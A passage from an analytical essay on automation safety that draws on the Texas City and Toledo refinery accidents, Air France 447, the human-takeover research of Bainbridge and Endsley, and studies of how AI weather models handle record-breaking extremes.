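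Texas City also bears on Rasmussen's claim that defences decay together. The level instrument, the sight glass, the back-up switch, a pressure control valve and the high-level alarm on the drum were all defective on the same day. If each had been defective 5% of the time, independently of the others, all five would have been defective together on about one day in 3.2 million. The weakness of this calculation is that investigators examined the plant because it had exploded. But an independent panel then examined all five of BP's US refineries and found significant process-safety problems at each. This supports Rasmussen's claim of a common cause, and shows that refineries can operate in poor condition without a disaster on this scale.

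### Toledo, 2022

The Toledo fire began with a new gauge. At the top of the refinery's crude-oil tower, a drum collects naphtha, a light and highly flammable liquid, with some water beneath it. During maintenance in 2022, BP changed the gauge that measured the water. Water began to spill into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 100% on the old gauge, but at 69% on the new one. Nobody told the operators about the difference.

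On the evening of 19 September, an operator partly closed the drum's water valve to send more water to another unit. The reading rose to 69% and stayed there, which could easily be mistaken for a steady level, but water was flowing out with the naphtha. The water disturbed the coker gas plant, which uses naphtha to remove sulphur compounds from gas, and this raised the pressure further downstream.

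A relief valve opened at about 3:20 a.m., and the night crew isolated it. Soon after 7 a.m. it opened again, and a second valve began to open and close so violently that the pipes shook. At 7:48 operators at the scene asked to route the flow around the affected equipment. A leak started at 7:54, and when they got permission a minute later, it kept them from reaching the bypass valve. At 8:12 a small drain pipe broke off. Water spray probably kept the escaping naphtha from igniting. The refinery shut down its naphtha hydrotreater, the main unit that processed the liquid further. It also put the coker gas plant into bypass, but left a gas pipe open between that plant and the refinery's fuel system.

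The crude tower kept running, but its naphtha could now go only to a storage tank. For most of the time between 1:30 and 3:30 p.m., the valve to storage was at or near fully open and the drum's level was above its highest alarm. In control engineering terms, the valve had saturated. The tower's pressure was also too high, and by 3 p.m. it had opened the relief valves or come close to opening them eight times.

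That afternoon, managers and engineers discussed whether to shut the unit down or to circulate oil through it without taking in any more, and decided to do neither. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it. The coordinator who took over for the night later told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that he had "no technical guidance on how to operate it" with so many units out of service. Of the two control-room operators that night, one had worked there alone for less than a month, and the other, who had six years' experience, had come in to help.

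At 4:56 p.m. a night operator started to remove light crude oil from the feed, because light crude yields more naphtha and the plant had few places to send it. The idea was sensible, but the change was too abrupt, with light crude falling from 32% of the feed to zero in under 15 minutes. When the heavier mixture reached the tower, temperatures rose, the cooling circuits failed one after another, and a surge of vapour condensed in the drum at the top, raising its level from 47% to 89% within five minutes.

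The operators feared that the drum would overflow into a compressor and shut down another unit, so they opened a valve to store the naphtha in the coker gas plant. They did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of that plant's tower. The tower filled in about 14 minutes, and at 6:09 p.m. naphtha began to flow through the open gas pipe into another drum, which supplied fuel gas to furnaces and boilers across the refinery.

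The fuel-gas drum's high-level alarm came on at 6:10, but the operators did not radio their colleagues outdoors for another six or seven minutes. During that time, their console received 55 alarms. Workers opened the drum's normal drains, but naphtha kept coming in and had reached the first furnace by 6:20.

Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, stayed to finish emptying the drum. They opened small valves that let liquid run onto the ground, then unbolted the cover from a larger valve. Other workers thought the liquid was a water-based solution that sometimes collected there, and the brothers may have thought so too. A gas detector sounded beside the drum, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. At 6:46 p.m. the vapour caught fire, probably at a nearby furnace, and both brothers died. An operator traced the naphtha to the open valve and closed it at 7:04.

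As at Texas City, an instrument kept giving plausible readings outside the conditions it was set up for. One of the fuel-gas drum's two level gauges was calibrated for a liquid about as dense as water. Naphtha is much lighter, so the reading stopped at around 67% although the liquid was above the gauge's range. When the workers opened a valve beside this gauge, the reading fell to zero, as if the drum had emptied.

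The drum was meant to mix gases and catch small amounts of liquid, so it was outside its intended range when an entire stream of naphtha arrived. The crude unit had been outside its normal range since the morning, when it lost its usual outlets. The operators did not see it that way, and one of them told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that he had considered the evening's events a "normal upset".

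BP had identified in its hazard studies that naphtha could overflow into the fuel gas. A BP safety booklet described a 1984 explosion at a Singapore refinery, where workers were draining liquid from a fuel-gas system after an upset. In 2019 naphtha had run through the same pipe into the same drum at Toledo, but BP's investigation had not led to any automatic protection. In Vicente and Rasmussen's classification, the overflow was an unfamiliar but anticipated event, the kind designers are supposed to provide for.

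Drift is harder to establish here than at Texas City. The clearest sign of it is that little changed after the 2019 overflow, which did no lasting harm. The new gauge and the half-isolated coker gas plant look more like changes whose effects nobody had worked out. Two decisions on the day, to leave the crude tower on and to protect the compressor, do reflect a wish to keep units running. But the people who made them were handling a crisis only hours old, which is too short a time for drift.

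The compressor at Toledo had the same effect as the furnace trip at Texas City. In both cases, operators avoided a shutdown they could see coming and moved liquid towards a place with no automatic protection. Adding a trip at one limit of the operating range can therefore increase the risk at another.

### Operating limits

Process plants have several layers of protection to keep them within their range, and the outermost is a set of written limits. The US process-safety regulation, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires companies to write operating procedures that include the limits, the consequences of going beyond them and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. The consequences tell an operator which side of a target is dangerous. At Texas City, the procedure gave a target level of 50% but did not explain the danger of keeping the outlet valve shut. Operators knew a low level could damage the furnace,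 so they erred on the high side.

Limits have less effect when everyday work does not match them. The Texas City procedure was described in its opening as "a guide", although procedures are mandatory under the regulation. Supervisors and operators could mark a step "not applicable" and do the work another way, without the hazard review that BP's rules required. Engineers had lowered the tower's relief valve settings from 70 pounds per square inch to just over 40, but the procedure did not reflect the change. Managers still certified it as up to date every year.

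A formal review doesn't always catch such changes. BP reviewed the new water gauge at Toledo and told operators about the replacement, but the review missed that 69% on the new gauge meant the same as 100% on the old one. The written limit could therefore stay the same while the boundary it described moved by 31 percentage points.

Some limits protect equipment from slow damage rather than a sudden loss of control. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 584 calls these "integrity operating windows". They cover conditions such as temperature and acidity that affect how fast metal corrodes or cracks, and they are graded by how quickly somebody has to respond. A pipe with 3 mm of metal to spare would last 30 years if it lost 0.1 mm a year inside its window, but 10 years if it lost 0.3 mm a year outside it. A week outside the window has no visible effect, so this kind of limit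 is especially easy to exceed under pressure for output.

Operators also need written limits for when to stop trying to restore normal operation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the Toledo refinery had no guidance on which abnormal conditions should lead operators to shut the crude tower down or circulate its contents. Operators had the authority to stop unsafe work, but to use it they had to decide under stress, and perhaps against colleagues, that a familiar kind of upset had become something worse. After the fire, the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure that requires operators to shut the tower down if its pressure stays too high for too long.

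### Alarms

An alarm is supposed to mean that the plant is near or past a limit and the operator has to act. The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 sets out how to design and manage alarms on this basis. A commonly accepted threshold for an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. If an operator needs about a minute to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond, ten alarms take up all ten minutes.

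Toledo was above this threshold for nearly 12 hours. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the console recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. Spending one minute on each would have kept five people fully occupied. One fault often sets off many alarms, so operators don't have to investigate every one, but they still have to find the one that matters. On the night shift, the rate ranged from 24 to 281 every ten minutes. The alarm on the fuel-gas drum had a high priority and its own colour, but operators didn't respond to it quickly.

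A monthly average can hide an alarm flood. If the Toledo console had received one alarm every ten minutes for the rest of a 30-day month, the 3,712 alarms would have raised the monthly average to only about 1.8 every ten minutes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore recommended that the refinery stop judging its alarms by a single monthly average. It also asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for individual floods to the standard, covering their number, length, total alarms and peak rate.

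The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that the refinery's new owner now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly. Staff record each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes and decide what to do about it. The agency has closed the recommendation. Better records should help engineers remove useless alarms, but the next severe upset will show whether that is enough, because floods occur when many parts of a plant go wrong together.

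Alarms can also become uninformative without an alarm flood. At Texas City, the high-level alarm stayed on throughout the fatal start-up, as operators expected when they filled the tower on purpose. Operators cannot use an alarm that comes on in nearly every start-up to identify a dangerous one. At Toledo, the crude tower's pressure alarm was on for about eight hours. Raising an alarm's setting so that it sounds less often may be reasonable, but someone has to check that operators would still have enough time to act before the plant reaches the boundary.

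The failed switch at Texas City illustrates the opposite problem, when an alarm's silence misleads operators. The alarm should have sounded when the night crew filled the tower past 78%, but it did not. Operators had no way of knowing that it should have, because the setting did not appear in the procedure, the training material or the control system. The day operator then took its silence as evidence that the level was low.

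### Trips

A trip acts without waiting for an operator, for example by closing a feed valve when a vessel is too full. The international standard IEC 61511 grades such safety systems in process plants by how often they may fail when needed. At the lowest grade, a trip has to work in more than nine cases out of ten, and each higher grade permits a tenth as many failures. A trip also needs to be independent of the ordinary controls, with its own sensor and preferably its own valve, because otherwise one fault can both cause the problem and disable the protection.

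Engineers combine these failure rates in a layer of protection analysis. Suppose a vessel would overflow once every ten years if nothing stopped it. An operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten, and a trip fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the vessel overflows about once in 10,000 years. Without the trip, it overflows about once in 100 years.

This calculation assumes that the operator's failures are independent of the upsets. But an upset that fills the vessel may also flood the operator with alarms, making the operator most likely to fail when the alarm is most needed. If the operator misses every such alarm, the vessel with a trip overflows once in 1,000 years, and the one without a trip overflows once in ten years. Toledo resembled the vessel without a trip. BP's hazard studies relied on operators to respond to alarms, on relief valves to protect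 the coker gas plant's tower from excess pressure, and on trips at the furnaces, but neither the valves nor the trips could stop naphtha from entering the fuel-gas system.

Relief valves can also move a hazard elsewhere. At Texas City they relieved the pressure on the tower but sent its contents to a stack near occupied trailers. People at the refinery had known for years that the stack was a poor design. Amoco had replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment in 1997, and in 2002 BP had rejected a proposal to connect them to a flare and chosen a cheaper option. At Toledo, a relief valve opened and closed so rapidly that it broke the pipe and started the day's emergency.

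The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a trip on the coker gas plant's tower would have automatically closed the naphtha feed when the level got too high. The naphtha would then have stayed in the crude tower's drum, and the compressor and the unit that depended on it would probably have shut down. This would have been expensive but much safer than what happened. Shutdowns like this make trips unpopular, particularly when a faulty sensor causes them.

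Operators sometimes have good reason to bypass a trip. For example, a trip that stops a pump whenever its outlet pressure is low would prevent the pump from starting, because the pressure is low until the pump is running. Technicians also bypass trips to test them. Somebody may then forget to restore the trip, or leave it off because the last three shutdowns were false alarms. A trip that fails on 1% of demands when active, but is bypassed 10% of the time, fails to act on about 11% of demands. The figure is higher if the trip is bypassed mainly during start-ups, when demands are more frequent.

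## Do people do better than machines outside the envelope?

People can sometimes cope with situations that nobody prepared them for, which is the main reason for keeping them in charge of machines that may leave their envelope. In the two-curve picture, this ability is a low, wide curve that stays the same whatever the machine does. That is doubtful, because someone who has spent the morning watching a machine control a process may meet an emergency without the recent practice or the good idea of what the process is doing that they would have had from controlling it by hand.

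### Skill, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen distinguished three levels of behaviour to explain how people handle both routine and novel situations. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a rule they have learned or been taught. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person must then work out what is happening from a mental model of the system, set a goal and try out possible plans in their head.

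He illustrated the levels with a flow meter. An operator holding a flow at its target follows the needle and adjusts the valve without thinking. If the valve is shut but the meter still shows a flow, the operator applies a rule and recalibrates the meter. If it still shows a flow after that, the operator has to reason about the pipes, and may suspect a leak. This kind of reasoning could give people a wide curve, because someone who understands the pipes can think of faults that no procedure mentions.

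Much automation has no equivalent of knowledge-based behaviour. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) applies Rasmussen's levels to MCAS, the software involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. When the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. On both flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down as its rules specified. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person watching the sensor reading could have worked out that the sensor was faulty, because an aircraft that climbs and accelerates normally is not stalling.

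The pilots could not see that reading, though. The same fault had caused many other alarms and instrument errors, which they were trying to diagnose when MCAS acted. Boeing's designers had expected them to recognise the problem and use an existing checklist. Human reasoning could have prevented the crashes only if the pilots had received the right information in time.

Even with good information, knowledge-based reasoning is slow. People can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once, so they trace connected causes one at a time. Rasmussen observed that people prefer strategies made of simple steps and seldom go back over their reasoning or develop a second explanation. A wrong assumption can therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

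People also have to notice that their rules no longer apply. During the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant, but a gauge showed a high water level. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted the gauge according to the emergency procedure and concluded there was too much water. Another said the crew had been trying to decide which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening. Rasmussen used their testimony to show how hard it is to stop looking for a rule that doesn't exist.

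### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge based *Ironies of Automation* partly on Rasmussen's work. She discussed displays based on his three levels and cited seven chapters of a 1981 book on fault diagnosis that he edited with William Rouse. She argued that automation removes the conditions in which people perform well and then relies on people in an emergency.

Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. They leave operators with whatever was too hard to automate, and may give little thought to supporting that arbitrary collection of tasks. Designers' own errors are also a major source of operating problems.

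Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of monitoring, the practised operator may control the process like a beginner, and can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and this requires more skill than normal running.

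People also forget knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. An operator who has to take over immediately must act on very little information.

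Monitoring does not keep people ready, because even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Companies also install a computer because it can decide faster and process more information than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

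Operators of a reliable system get hardly any of the regular practice that an unreliable one would give them, so training has to make up for it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves in situations the instructions don't cover.

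Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard for the person monitoring them to notice. This recommendation conflicts with the two-curve picture, in which graceful degradation is a virtue.

Her paper is mostly an argument from psychology, and some of the studies she cited show benefits from automation. In one experiment, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, where there was more to do. In another, pilots reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it left them free to think. Automation that keeps working during an emergency can therefore help people handle it better. The ironies she describes apply mainly when the automation stops or malfunctions.

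### Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. By then valid airspeed readings had largely returned. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected,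 killing all 228 people on board.

Airbus had a procedure for the initial problem, unreliable airspeed, so the crew did not need to invent a response. Keeping roughly the same pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft flying. In Vicente and Rasmussen's classification, this was an unfamiliar but anticipated event. But French investigators found that neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in that procedure or in manual flying.

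The crew's information got worse as the stall deepened. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data behind the stall warning and the warning stopped. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the data became valid and the warning started again. A crew that assumed an alarm meant the last action was wrong would have pulled the nose back up. To interpret the warning correctly, the crew needed to understand how it worked, and they had very little time.

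The autopilot on flight 447 failed obviously, as Bainbridge recommended automatic systems should, but this was not enough. She recognised that operators can't simply shut down an aircraft as they can some plants, because somebody has to stabilise it. For such cases she suggested that operators could "buy time" with responses they had practised until they were automatic. The co-pilots had no such practice for this failure at this altitude.

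The accident shows that a person's performance after a sudden handover can drop as steeply as any machine's. It does not show that people usually fail when they lose their airspeed readings at cruising altitude, because other crews in similar Airbus aircraft had lost theirs and continued safely.

### The conundrum and the lumberjack effect

In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley generalised this problem as the automation conundrum. As designers make a system more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators lose situation awareness and become less likely to be able to take over when needed. She recommended addressing this through better interfaces and how people and automation share control, for example by varying how much the automation does.

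A meta-analysis published in 2014 tested a similar prediction, that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later steps in this sequence or does more of the work within a step.

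The researchers combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
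| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is clearer than the loss after a breakdown. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that people did worse after using more automation, three found practically no relationship and one found the opposite. The researchers worked from rankings because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the correlations show only the direction of the effect, and the −0.34 does not measure how much performance people lost.

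The loss seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this change, the correlation for manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since people who no longer make decisions get less practice at making them. But the figure appears to come from just two experiments, too few to establish where designers should stop automating.

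### A test with nuclear operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same predictions on licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator. Eight crews carried out procedures manually and with three degrees of computer support. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to stop the leak by closing a second valve. The fault mattered again later, when a disturbance and then a reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use.

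Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. The predicted changes in workload and in performance during the failure did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, disputed the test in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected that the valve had failed, not the automation, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether better routine performance came with worse performance during failures. The awareness questionnaire asked operators after each scenario which plant measurements had been important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

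The dispute resumed in 2024, when a journal published 15 commentaries on how to define an automation failure. Critics of the nuclear experiment added that crews would expect a stuck valve after the first scenario. The experimenters replied that crews still varied widely in whether and when they closed the second valve. They also cited a reanalysis with data from two more scenarios, which again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They defended their questionnaire by saying that plant specialists had designed it for this kind of work, and argued that operators might have disliked the automation simply because it was new.

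The objection about the valve is partly convincing. When the valve stuck, the software could not go on to the next step of the procedure, so it stopped at a recognisable point and left the crew to deal with a fault elsewhere. The experiment shows that trained crews can use a highly automated procedure without losing track of the plant, at least in these scenarios. It provides little evidence about software that gives wrong instructions, or about an autopilot that hands over an aircraft without warning.

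In reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers cannot reliably predict performance in complex systems from experimental data. If they are right, their own result may not extend to cockpits either. Neither side has shown how large the lumberjack effect is in professional work.

The 2024 exchange did produce some agreement about experiments. None of the commentaries defended the usual laboratory failure, in which automation stops working for no apparent reason, as representative of real work. Such experiments may exaggerate the problem, because real operators often learn when their equipment is likely to fail. They may also understate it, because most include several failures in one session, and people often miss the first but do better on later ones. In a very reliable system, the first failure may be the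 only one an operator sees.

### Skill loss in cockpits and clinics

Some of the best evidence on skill loss comes from a 2014 study in which Stephen Casner and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. These results suggest that Bainbridge was right to worry about operators losing knowledge, but that well-learned manual skills may last longer than she feared. If so, short sessions of hand flying would not be enough practice unless pilots also had to navigate and diagnose faults.

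Aids built with machine learning may have a similar effect on what people notice. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such a system with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

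Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that doctors had begun to rely on the AI to direct their attention and searched less well when it was off.

The study was observational, so something else could have caused the decline. Including those with AI, the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 74% more than before, and busier doctors may have examined patients less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully adjust for. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original rate without it. Earlier trials had generally found that such systems raise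 detection, so the doctors may have lost a lot of skill, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, or whether practice without AI would reverse it.

If the loss is real, it also matters when the AI is on, because a doctor who searches less carefully is less likely to notice an adenoma that the AI misses. The doctor and the AI then tend to fail on the same patients, which makes the doctor a weaker safeguard than you would expect from their earlier unaided record.

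### A curve that depends on the machine

The two-curve picture therefore needs at least two curves for the person, one for someone doing the work and another for someone taking it over. How well someone takes over depends on practice, information about what has gone wrong, and the time available. Automation affects all three, so engineers cannot assume that a person who takes over from a failed machine will perform as well as they did before the work was automated.

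Endsley's conundrum does not imply that reliable automation is more dangerous overall. Takeovers may go worse but also become rarer. Take an invented machine whose failures all cause the same harm unless the operator recovers from them:

| Machine failures per million hours | Share the operator fails to recover | Unrecovered failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| 5,000 | 12% | 600 |
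| 100 | 40% | 40 |

Halving the machine's failure rate makes the system less safe here because the operator becomes more than twice as likely to fail. Cutting it to a hundredth makes the system much safer, even though the operator is eight times as likely to fail as at the start. Once the machine is more than 20 times as reliable as in the first row, the system is safer even if the operator never recovers from a failure. The danger is greatest for moderate improvements, which can make the operator complacent while the machine still fails fairly often.

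Operators of reliable machines get little practice at handling failures. By the same figures, an operator who works 1,500 hours a year would face 15 failures a year in the first row, but only one every six or seven years in the last. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so she wanted training for extreme situations to cover general strategies rather than specific responses. Displays that show how a process works can help give operators the information they need, as in the earlier tests of ecological displays.

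Training cannot easily give operators more time to respond. An operator can sensibly take over a process that stays safe for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

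## Do learned systems show the same pattern?

The designers of an autopilot or a furnace trip decide which conditions it should handle and write rules for them. Engineers instead fit a learned system's behaviour to data, so the range of conditions it can handle depends on what the data covered, and no specification gives the limits of that range. A published operational design domain lists only the conditions the maker intends the system to handle.

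### What training leaves open

A learned system is in effect a function *f* that turns an input *x*, such as today's weather, into an answer *f*(*x*), such as tomorrow's. Training adjusts the function to make its average loss over *n* examples as small as possible:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the correct answer for example *x*ᵢ, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, such as the squared error. Every term in the sum comes from an example in the data. If no example is hotter than 30 °C, the function's values above 30 °C have no effect on *L*.

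Suppose an electricity company recorded demand of 100, 110 and 120 megawatts on days of 20, 25 and 30 °C. The formulas 60 + 2*T* and 60 + 2*T* + 0.1(*T* − 20)(*T* − 25)(*T* − 30), where *T* is the temperature, both fit these data with a loss of zero, because the extra term in the second is zero at all three temperatures. At 40 °C, however, the first predicts 140 megawatts and the second 440. The data give no reason to prefer either formula. In practice the choice depends on the system's design and training method, which usually favour smooth functions like the first. Learned systems therefore often perform well some way beyond their data, although nobody can guarantee it.

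Conditions that are rare in the training data have almost as little influence on training as conditions that are missing from it. If one example in 10,000 comes from a violent storm, and the loss on that example is 100 times higher than usual, storms raise the average loss by only about 1%. A developer who looks only at the average could easily overlook them.

The edge of a learned system's operating range is harder to find because its inputs can have so many dimensions. An aircraft's flight envelope fits on a chart of speed against altitude, but a camera image has thousands of dimensions. Even if only twenty independent conditions mattered, such as glare, rain and traffic density, and each stayed within its usual range 95% of the time, all twenty would be within range together only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A driving system that failed whenever any condition was unusual would be useless,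 so a learned system has to cope with new combinations of familiar things.

### How conditions can change

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. It can take several forms that need different remedies.

Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a taxi company trains its driving system mostly on dry roads and then opens in a rainy city. If the system makes a mistake on 1% of dry trips and 5% of wet ones, raising the share of wet trips from 10% to 50% increases its overall mistake rate from 1.4% to 3%, even though it drives no worse in the rain than before. The company can predict this increase if it has measured performance in rain separately.

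The relation between an input and its correct answer can also change. If a city bans right turns at red lights, a junction that looks the same as last week now requires different behaviour. More training data from before the ban would only reinforce the outdated behaviour. Google Flu Trends had this problem during the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

The loss formula does not determine how a system responds to a wholly new kind of input. If no training example showed a road under deep water, the system's response to one depends on what the learned function happens to output for it. That response may be sensible, because water resembles other obstacles, or it may not.

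### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting offers unusually good measurements, because forecasters can check every forecast against what happened. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from past weather data, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physical model.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They found the records for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, then collected later cases that broke them. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave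 can account for many heat records.

The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew "almost linearly" with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Even taken at face value, this means the AI models' performance declined gradually rather than suddenly.

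Even the best possible single-value forecast would show part of this slope. Each of these AI models gives a single value, and training on squared error pushes that value towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C. On days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41.1 °C, so the forecast is on average about 3.1 °C too low. On days above 42 °C, it is on average about 4.7 °C too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Beyond the record*, as do Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*.

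The objection doesn't explain why HRES did better, though. A single random draw from the same bell curve would also average 38 °C on the record days, so it would fall short by the same amount. HRES must either contain more information about the coming records or lean towards extremes in general. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that it leans towards extremes. Zhang is an author of both papers. HRES forecast extremes more often than the AI models did, and false alarms dominated its scores, while misses dominated theirs. A test restricted to records that occurred penalises misses and ignores false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had tried to guard against this by also testing cases in which the forecast itself broke the record, and HRES still did better.

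Biegert and colleagues traced the differences mainly to miscalibration (forecasts that are systematically too high or too low) and much less to an inability to tell risky days from safe ones. Miscalibration is the easier problem to fix. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically recalibrated every model's forecasts before comparing them and found that GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

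The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, using two-day forecasts of the heat and cold records of 2020. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the forecasts were compared with ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were compared with the analysis from which HRES starts its own forecasts. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both datasets, so the evidence of a weakness in these AI models is strongest for wind.

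Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction reduced the figure for the physics-based ensemble to 9–16%. The AI ensembles still did better than the corrected one on scores that also penalise false alarms.

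Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with a physics-based ensemble on 2022 weather over land. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better on heat beyond the local record. When the researchers raised the threshold to two local standard deviations above the record, the advantage grew to 55–62%, the opposite of what the two-curve picture predicts. However, only 28 observations passed the higher threshold, and on those, WeatherNext 2, one of the AI ensembles, had errors about 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. It scored better overall because it seldom forecast such extreme heat when it did not occur, whereas the physics-based ensemble forecast it about eight times too often. Wessel and colleagues, who checked forecasts against a different analysis and counted all records, found that the same physics-based ensemble forecast too few records.

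The results for cold are more convincing, since all four AI ensembles also had smaller errors on the deepest cold records that occurred. The results for wind were mixed, and the smallest of the four models scored 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at the wind record.

A local record is also an imperfect test of whether weather falls outside a model's training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that global training data may include similar conditions from elsewhere. This may be why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues cite that forecast as a counterexample to their own general finding.

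They also found that the three AI models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. Checking one AI model against another is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, and a physics-based model may be worth keeping for comparison even where it is less accurate.

### Robotaxis and the San Francisco power cut

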